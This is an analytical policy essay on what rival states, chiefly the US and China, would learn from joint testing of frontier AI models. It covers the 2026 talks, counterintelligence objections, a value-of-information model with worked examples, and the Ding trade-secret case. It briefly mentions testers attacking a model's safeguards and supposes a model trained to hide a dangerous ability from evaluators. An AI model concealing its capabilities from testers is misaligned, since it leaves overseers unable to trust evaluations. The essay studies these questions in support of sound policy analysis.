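# What Rival States Would Learn from Joint AI Testing That Spying and Open Publication Do Not Already Tell Them

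## What is joint AI testing between rivals, and why do security officials object?

In joint AI testing, two states examine an artificial intelligence model together, or run agreed tests on each other's models and share the results. The proposals mostly concern the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind at the cutting edge, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Supporters want both governments to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before a model reaches the public. The main objection comes from counterintelligence officials, who work to stop foreign states from obtaining their country's secrets. A government that learns something useful about a model from a test may also learn something the model's home country wants to keep secret.

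### Models, weights and tests

The models are computer programs that take in text or other data and produce text, code or actions. Developers create this behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its maker's knowledge, change it by further training, and remove its safeguards. The methods, data and code used to produce the weights are a separate secret, which a copy of the weights only partly reveals.

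Most customers never hold the weights. They have API access, meaning they send queries over the internet to the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer can log every query and close a customer's account, but another company can still collect many answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and once a user has downloaded it, the developer can no longer control what happens to it. Chinese developers release almost all their models this way, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution essay.

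A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that fails at the first request may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more attempts, so testers use techniques called elicitation to draw out its best performance. A safety test examines how the model behaves and whether its protections hold. For example, in April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. A capability test would measure how well the underlying model attacks software, while in a safety test, testers would try to get past the blocks. Both results are sensitive,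 because a capability score gives some indication of a country's offensive potential and a record of successful attacks on the safeguards shows how to defeat them.

Testers with pre-release access can also use a model before the public or customers can. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body that tests advanced models.

### Three degrees of contact

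The mildest form of joint testing is parallel testing with shared methods. Each state tests its own models at home and shares only its methods with the other. These can range from a written procedure (how many attempts a model gets, who reviews the result) to the test tasks and the software that scores them. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend something close to this, with government experts comparing testing protocols and ways of attacking a model to find its faults. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that neither side should test, or hold back, only because the other has promised to do the same.

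States can go further and exchange results. Each state still withholds its models but reports their scores, and perhaps records of what the models did. The receiving state learns about a system it has never had access to, and has to trust the report. A government that wanted to hide a strength could use weak elicitation and truthfully report a low score. Agreed testing methods make this harder but do not rule it out.

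Hands-on testing removes much of that dependence, since one state's testers put their own questions to the other state's model. It also alarms counterintelligence services more than any other form of joint testing, and the risk depends heavily on how much access the testers get. They might send queries through an API while the host logs everything. They might work on the host's premises with a version of the model that has no safeguards. At most, the host could hand over the weights, which would let the testers do anything with the model that its maker can.

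### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years. They took up the subject again when President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue.

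Little of this was formal until September. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry counts an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the dialogue's first session. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews, quotes both countries' announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the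 Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions testing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, when Bessent said in a New York speech that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Reuters reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the mildest form of contact, in which each government describes how it checks models. It would not give either side's testers access to the other's unreleased models or commit either side to reporting test scores.

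Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing either government had made public by 21 November indicates that they have agreed to or held a joint test of a frontier model.

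The US would have to reverse its policy to let Chinese officials test the strongest American models hands-on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable. By mid-July it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander favour the dialogue but would keep Chinese access to US models off its agenda, and they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive".

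Joint testing also raises the practical question of who would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement from the two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and authorise follow-up.

### The case against

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the technical objection most clearly. RAND does not oppose contact, and it starts from a Cold War precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a safer rival made America safer. RAND sees a difficulty in doing the same with AI, because the technology that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too.

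Some of its examples are direct. Developers use human ratings to train a model to give answers that people rate more highly, and this works equally well for values that Americans would support and for Communist Party ideology. Other examples are indirect. Research into the inner workings of models, done to make them safer, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is worth most to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are under US export controls.

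The example most relevant to joint testing is an evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. RAND points out that a developer could use such an evaluation to train that ability. The evaluation typically consists of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. A developer can set the same tasks thousands of times during training and use the program to reward each success. So even parallel testing, in which neither state has access to the other's model, can pass on something valuable if the two states swap tasks and scoring software. Sharing a written procedure reveals far less, and Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover either kind of exchange.

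RAND also addresses the obvious objection that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of these things themselves. It concedes that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. The commentary does not estimate how many weeks or months a shared evaluation would save a Chinese developer, and without that figure readers cannot judge whether the leak would be serious or trivial.

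Another argument in the commentary is that China might put AI into weapons and other critical systems sooner if the AI were more reliable. US officials once withheld permissive action links from Pakistan over a similar fear, that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had them. This objection to helping China with AI safety would apply even if a joint test leaked no secrets, so it needs a separate response.

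RAND advises keeping to less technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, the thresholds at which a model should cause alarm, and incident reporting. It expects the United States to learn from China about incident reporting, because all three AI regulations that China had in force in January 2025 required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

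Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* raises concerns about Beijing's motives, whereas RAND's concern is what the technology reveals. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing shortly before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and argued that Beijing treats safety talks, like chip smuggling and distillation, as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He also doubts that China would keep to an agreement on AI safety and thinks that nobody could verify one. He recommends a dialogue limited to safety and much tighter export controls, which he believes could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months.

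McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, he writes, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch. The meeting is good evidence that Beijing's priority was relief from the controls, but weaker evidence that Beijing uses such meetings to collect secrets, since a government trying to do that would presumably have sent engineers. McGuire does not discuss joint testing specifically, and he supports a narrow dialogue.

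Still, the two arguments are stronger together than apart. RAND explains how safety work can carry capability with it, and McGuire explains why China would make the most of whatever it received. If the gap really is eight months, a leak worth two months would close a quarter of it. A hands-on test would also bring in people whose job is to notice things, and the host could not afterwards make them forget what they had seen. (Ben Bucknall and co-authors, who divide the dangers of technical cooperation between rivals into four separate risks, give a finer account of what might escape.)

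### China's own fears

Chinese authorities also have security worries about contact with American AI companies, and they acted on several of them in 2026. In June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, warned developers about grey-market services that relay queries to foreign models, because it feared privacy breaches and an illicit trade in data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

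A sharper dispute followed in July, over Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reports that the e-commerce and technology group Alibaba listed the tool as high-risk software and banned its staff from using it after finding that Anthropic had tracked Chinese users with hidden code. Days later the National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry, told users that some versions contained a "security backdoor" that could send their locations and identifiers to Anthropic's servers without consent. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when the news report *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) appeared. Anthropic already bars users in China from its products, but there are many ways around the restriction.

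Beijing also fears what the models can do. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. This worry gives China a reason to examine American models closely, though the Claude Code affair gives it a reason to avoid them.

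On 15 September China also introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since the start of the year. By late September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Bloomberg's sources attributed part of the anxiety behind the restrictions to the American company Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI firm Manus, which Beijing later made Meta undo.

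The engineers best suited to joint testing, who could test an American model or show a Chinese one to visitors, are the people Beijing least wants to meet Americans. A Chinese team that queried an American model on American computers would also reveal its questions, and the host could infer from them what China considers dangerous and how skilled its testers are. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, nonetheless wants more contact. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and she thinks the two sides could converge on evaluation methods and on what they expect of tests before release. She asks for safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers need not fear that taking part will limit their later travel or damage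 their institutions.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

China already has better sources of information than the joint tests American officials object to. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reported that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies. China has called the accusation groundless. If it is even roughly right, a few weeks of supervised queries in a joint test would add very little to what China has already obtained. The baseline, meaning everything a rival can learn without a joint test, also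 includes what it gets from insiders, hackers, downloadable models and published research.

The reply is weakest for models that nobody can buy. Distillation through commercial accounts works only on models that are on sale, but the tests that governments care about most would take place before release, or on a model like Mythos that its maker has held back. A joint test of such a model could show a rival something that its other sources do not, unless it has already stolen the information.

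Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, so American testers can already download and examine them without asking Beijing. For the United States, joint testing could add access to models that Chinese companies have not yet released or have decided to keep private. Bessent has said that Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). But American officials who want to see more of China's unreleased models must expect China to ask for the same.

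Whether a joint test is worth its risks therefore depends on how much it would add to what the rival already knows, and how much one's own side would learn that it couldn't learn from any other source. Washington and Beijing each have to make that judgment for themselves.

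## How can the added value of one more intelligence source be measured?

Decision theorists value information by the decisions it improves. A commuter who always carries an umbrella gains nothing from a weather forecast, however accurate. If a dry forecast would persuade her to leave the umbrella at home, the forecast is worth the average improvement in how her days turn out.

Chen and Waggoner (2017) generalize this idea in *Informational Substitutes*. For each report a source might produce, they take the best decision given that report and calculate how well it would turn out on average. The value of the source, V, is the average of these results, weighted by the probability of each report. With no source, V is the average outcome of the best decision based on prior beliefs alone.

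What matters for joint testing is a difference between two such values. Let B be the baseline and j the joint test. The marginal intelligence value of the test is

V(B and j) − V(B)

For a single decision-maker who knows how reliable her sources are, the added value of another source is never negative, because she can always ignore the new report. It is zero if no possible report would change what she does, for instance because it would come too late to act on.

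Intelligence analysts arrived at much the same measure during the Cold War. Oldham's *A Value for Information*, an article in a CIA journal, describes simulated nuclear wars in which American planners aim their weapons using a deliberately wrong estimate of Soviet forces. It measures the effect of the error by the extra damage the United States suffers compared with a war fought on correct information. With the forces expected for 1970, locating Soviet missile sites more precisely stopped helping once the average error fell below about 1,500 feet. When Oldham assumed much smaller but more accurate American warheads and much better protected Soviet sites, the limit fell to about 300 feet. More precise results from a joint test would also stop helping at some point. If the United States would strengthen its power grid against any Chinese model that scored above 50% on a hacking test, it would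 gain nothing from learning that the score was 83% rather than 80%.

The measure can also be applied in hindsight. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, told Congress that a US oversight board with access to classified material had reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records and found no case in which they had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records did produce leads, but they had "little unique value" because they largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting itself. So V(j) was above zero, but V(B and j) − V(B) was close to zero.

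### A worked example

Suppose that a rival's next model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into power stations, with probability 0.3. Preparing for it costs 10 units. Being caught unprepared costs 50. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.)

With no information, a state that always prepares loses 10 and a state that never prepares loses 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, so the best policy is to prepare. With perfect information, the state would prepare only when the ability existed, and its average loss would be 0.3 × 10 = 3. A perfect test is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 to a state that has no other source.

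Now the state also has spies and other sources that are right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. They raise an alarm with probability 0.38 (0.24 from dangerous models and 0.14 from harmless ones), and the state then pays 10 to prepare. They miss a dangerous model with probability 0.06, which costs the state 50. The expected cost is 3.8 + 3 = 6.8, so a perfect test can save at most another 3.8. If the sources are right 95% of the time, the expected cost is 3.95 and a perfect test can save at most 0.95.

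| Accuracy of existing sources | Expected cost without the test | Value added by a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 10 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 3.95 | 0.95 |

In the 60% row, the source saves the state nothing because the state prepares even after an all-clear. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10/50, or 20%, and an all-clear from a source that is right 60% of the time lowers the chance only from 30% to about 22%.

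A real joint test would sometimes be wrong. If it were also right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent of those of the existing sources, it would lower the expected loss from 6.8 to 6.0, a gain of 0.8. The same test would be worth 3.2 to a state with no other source. It would add nothing if it failed in exactly the same cases as the existing sources, for example because the developer had trained the model to hide the ability from anyone who looked for it.

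In this example, the test saves the state 10 if it gives an all-clear and nothing if it gives an alarm, because the state would have prepared anyway. If the chance of danger were 0.1 instead, a state without the test would do best not to prepare, at an expected cost of 5. A perfect test would then be worth 4, all of it from alarms. Whether a government wants a test for reassurance or for warning therefore depends on what it would do without one.

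The calculation also assumes that the visiting state knows how reliable the test is. Suppose the host rigs the test so that every model passes, and the visiting state trusts the result and never prepares. Its expected loss is then 15, which is worse than having no test.

### When a new source is worth more than it seems

Better existing sources usually make a new one less valuable, but sometimes they make it more valuable. Chen and Waggoner distinguish between substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complements, which are worth more. For a commuter worried about rain, a barometer and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since she would learn much the same thing from either. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

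Two weak sources can be complements in the worked example as well. A source that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing by itself. But if two such sources with unrelated errors both give the all-clear, the chance of danger falls to 16%, low enough to skip the preparations. Using both sources lowers the expected cost from 10 to 9.4.

A joint test could make a stolen document more useful by confirming part of it. Suppose Chinese intelligence has bought what looks like an internal report on an unreleased American model, including its scores on several hacking tasks and a chapter on how its developer trained it. The report may be a forgery, or the Americans may have planted it, so Chinese engineers hesitate to spend a year's computing budget on its advice. If a joint test then produces the same scores, the engineers have good reason to trust the training chapter too, although nobody discussed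 training during the test. An official who counted only what the testers saw would underestimate the test's value to China.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar danger in a proposal for the United States and China to monitor the computing used for large training runs. Even a narrow report on chip use could help reveal a laboratory's development schedule if an analyst compared it with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications. Daley adds that the rival could keep the data and analyse it again later with better tools. To judge a disclosure, a government would therefore have to guess what information and tools the rival has now and may acquire later.

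A new source also keeps its full value when the baseline does not cover its subject. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on a country's public AI products would not reveal non-public uses, such as large disinformation operations, cyberattacks or unsafe research. More queries to those products would not fill that gap. Similarly, distilling a commercially available American model would reduce the value of testing an unreleased one only to the extent that the two are alike.

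Whether two sources duplicate each other also depends on what the user wants to do. Chen and Waggoner found that, outside trivial cases, there are generally no sources that substitute for each other in every decision. A ministry deciding whether to repair its networks may need only a leaked list of test scores, so a joint test would add nothing. An engineer choosing what to train next might learn a good deal from watching the model fail in the joint test. The claim that China "already has" some information is therefore incomplete without a stated use.

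### Five kinds of information

Five kinds of information from a test matter, and they differ in who can use them and how long they stay useful. Adding them into a single total would hide these differences.

The most obvious thing to learn is how capable a model is, meaning what it can do, where it fails and how well its safeguards hold. Governments need this information to plan their defences. Developers can use it too, because if a rival's model can do something, they know it is achievable. The information goes out of date when the next model arrives.

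Information about how a model was made covers its training data, methods, code and design. It is most valuable to a developer who is behind, and it can stay useful for several generations of models. A government that only wants to know whether to prepare for an attack needs it much less.

A rival that had stolen a model's weights could query the model as much as it liked. Supervised queries in a joint test would teach it almost nothing more about the model's abilities, unless the hosts showed it better elicitation techniques. Query access does not make the weights redundant in the same way, because a rival cannot reconstruct a large model's exact weights from the answers to some queries.

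Information about timing and plans includes when a developer will finish and release its next model and what the state intends to do with it. This information can be very valuable, but only for a short time. For example, a release date is worth nothing once the model has been released.

Finally, the visitors' questions can show the hosts what the visitors know and fear. A question about a particular flaw in a power station's control system shows that the visitors know about the flaw, and perhaps that they worry about their own power stations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information, and that estimating the threat from AI hacking may require detailed knowledge of a country's own infrastructure. Partly for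 such reasons, the paper rates evaluations as harder for rivals to cooperate on than shared protocols or research into verification.

### Setting one side's gain against the other's

So far the calculation has covered one state's gain. Before agreeing to a test, a government also has to consider what the rival would gain and how much that would hurt. For the United States the balance is

net value = US gain − h × China's gain

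Each country's gain is V(B and j) − V(B), calculated from its own baseline and decisions. The factor h is the harm to the United States from each unit of Chinese gain. Beijing has to do the same calculation from its side, with its own estimate of the harm, and a voluntary test will take place only if both governments expect a net benefit.

The harm factor is negative when a rival's gain makes one's own country safer, as Washington believed when it shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. If a test showed China how to stop criminals from misusing a Chinese model, Americans would benefit too. They would not benefit in the same way if it showed a Chinese laboratory a better training method. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish cooperation that advances AI capabilities everywhere from cooperation that advances a rival's capabilities relative to one's own. Only the second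 kind narrows a leader's advantage, though a state may also dislike faster progress in general.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) analyse the same trade-off for weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other can sometimes detect this with its own spies and satellites. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they may also show the inspecting state how to fight the other more effectively. A deal works only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without putting the inspected state in too much danger, and often no level of inspection does both. They argue that this is why most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without the other's help.

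Joint testing need not involve any promise to limit AI, so testers do not have to detect cheating. But it has the same problem that access adds most where little is already known, and those are often the subjects on which the host has most left to hide. The United States could learn more from testing an unreleased Chinese model than from testing one it can download, but China would also give away more. An agreement might reduce this problem by fixing in advance what the testers can see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. Daley thinks careful design can reduce such leakage but some of it is unavoidable.

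A rival would have learned many things later anyway, through its own research or from another source, so a leak of one of them is worth only the time it saves. Suppose Chinese engineers would work out a certain training method in six months, and each month of using it is worth 1 unit to them. Revealing the method in a joint test today gives them 6 units. If the American developer is going to publish it in two months, the test gives them only 2.

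This simple multiplication counts every month equally, however, so it would understate the harm if progress became much faster, the case that worried RAND. Daley considers the extreme case, in which the leading country expects that a large enough lead would become permanent. That country would have little reason to join even a limited exchange of warnings.

The time saved also matters to the state seeking warning. If it needs three months to repair its networks, a test result that arrives three months before the model's release gives it time to finish, while one that arrives a month before allows only partial repairs. Daley makes the same point about prohibited training runs, where discovery provides "information, not a warning" if it comes after the developer has trained and copied the model.

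### What outsiders can estimate

There is public evidence for several of the quantities. Anyone can measure the abilities of models that are on sale or free to download. Researchers can count the months between the release of an American model and that of the first Chinese model to match it, which gives a rough idea of how much time a leak could save. McGuire, for example, estimates an eight-month gap, though an average for whole models may be a poor guide to the time saved by leaking any particular method.

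Oldham suggests valuing a better estimate of Soviet forces by working out how much it would reduce the damage to the United States, then asking how much it would cost to achieve the same reduction with extra weapons instead. For a leaked training method, the equivalent would be the cost of the extra computing that a Chinese developer would need to reach the same performance without it. Chip prices and published studies of training efficiency make a rough calculation possible, but it would understate the method's value if US export controls kept the developer from buying the extra chips.

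The secret part of the baseline is much harder to measure. Neither American nor Chinese officials know everything the other side's spies have obtained, and the public knows less than either government. Even after the event, it can be impossible to separate the contributions of different sources, as American intelligence agencies found in their 1999 damage assessment on Chinese nuclear espionage. Outsiders also cannot see which government decisions a test result would change, or how far the errors of secret sources overlap with those of a test. Even people with full access must use judgment to estimate the chance that an unreleased model is dangerous and the harm from being unprepared.

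Governments have not always made such comparisons systematically. Medine's board later urged US intelligence agencies to develop a method for assessing the "relative value" of their counterterrorism programmes. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the recommendation.

Some decisions do not require exact figures. In the worked example, once the existing sources are accurate enough to affect the decision, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the value of a perfect test by 0.19 units. If the harm from what the rival learned were 2 units, the test would be worth holding only if the existing sources were right less than about 89% of the time. Officials who had read the secret reports might be able to say whether the sources were more or less accurate than that, even if they could not agree on a number.

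## What do insiders and hackers already take from AI companies?

The best public evidence of what China already knows through secret means comes from American courts, mostly from one case. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers while he was looking for work and then starting a business in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

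Supporters of joint testing can cite Ding to argue that a few supervised test sessions are little cause for worry when an employee can copy designs that took Google a decade to develop. The strength of that argument depends on what he took, whether it reached anyone in China, and whether a test would have revealed the same things.

### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. He wrote programs that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models, work efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about Google's machines, software and models. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he copied documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

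About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, who had offered him the post of chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build a cluster management system, software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they operate as one supercomputer. He did not tell Google about either company.

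Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme for start-ups, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of its shares in return for capital. Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. A few days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state-sponsored schemes that pay researchers to bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

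At first Google noticed only some later uploads, which Ding made from China on 2 December. When an investigator questioned him about them, he said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google heard about his speech to investors, searched his network history and found the earlier files, nineteen months after he had made the first copy. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight and arrested him two months later.

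Press reports put the size of the theft at anywhere from 500 to 14,000 files, mainly because they count different things. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 files when they first charged Ding, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade* (March 2024), and more than 1,000 a year later. Their final total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The 14,000 "files" in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) are almost certainly pages. Prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents, about a twelfth, as trade secrets. These presumably make up the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found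 Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, which would be about a seventh of all the pages.

### What the courts decided

Ding's lawyers did not dispute that he had copied the documents. They argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets, which by law must be secret, reasonably protected and valuable because they are secret. They told the jury that much of the technology was already in Google's public patents and that one item marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) also reports the defence's argument that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours.

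Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

The espionage charges failed because the evidence of Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state dated from September to December 2023, and he had finished copying the charged documents by that spring. Prosecutors also pointed to his download of the documents to his own computer in December, but Judge Chhabria objected that they had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft. He had already ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the crime, as Courthouse News reported. But he saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023,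 the judge wrote, Ding had only formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts his fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

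The State Department went further than the court and on 19 October imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three connected investment entities. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" (Tang, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

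### What a model tester would have seen

Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories, which the table compares with what testers would see by querying a model and reading its answers. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is an AI chip that Google designs for itself, and a SmartNIC is a network card that moves data quickly between machines and takes that work off their main processors.

| What Ding took | What a rival could use it for | What a tester would see |
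|---|---|---|
| Instruction sets and internal specifications of the TPU's main components | Designing a similar chip | Nothing |
| Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Building similar machines and linking them together | How fast the answers arrive |
| Design of the software that manages TPUs | Dividing a training run among thousands of chips | Nothing, unless the service slows down or fails |
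| Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Getting more work out of chips bought from others | How fast the answers arrive |
| Design of the software that manages GPUs | Dividing a training run among thousands of GPUs | Nothing, unless the service slows down or fails |
| Specifications of a SmartNIC chip component | Designing faster network hardware | Nothing |
| Design of the SmartNIC's software | Moving data between machines with less delay | Nothing |

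Any paying customer can measure how fast a model responds, but that speed gives only a faint clue to the hardware. Visitors running a test on the host's premises might learn a little more if the hosts were careless about which rooms they let them enter, but they would not learn the chip specifications.

The stolen documents would have been just as little help to someone who wanted test results. The 105 documents fall into seven categories, none of which covers a model's weights, its training data, its skill at hacking or the weak points in its safeguards. A Chinese official could not learn from them whether Google's next model could break into a power station. The other 1,150 documents may have dealt with other subjects.

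The Ding case therefore shows that thieves can get secrets more valuable than anything in an ordinary test, but it does not show that a rival would learn little from a test. Theft and testing reveal different things, so having one kind of information hardly lowers the value of the other. Stolen secrets might even make test material more useful. Training a model on shared test tasks, the danger that RAND described, takes a lot of computing, and a developer that had learned from Google how to run its chips more efficiently could do more of it.

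The case also leaves open whether China's baseline grew at all. Ding's lawyer said of the documents that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", and the judge saw no sign of a plan to give them to officials. The State Department's finding about Zhisuan suggests otherwise, but the department did not have to prove it in a criminal trial. Whatever Google had already patented was part of the baseline before Ding copied anything.

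Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs he took were meant to reduce Google's dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese companies under US export controls have an even stronger reason to reduce theirs. But the documents date from 2023 or earlier, and Google has since introduced several newer TPUs. The methods for coordinating thousands of chips have probably kept their value longer than the specifications of any one chip.

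### Other thefts, charges and suspicions

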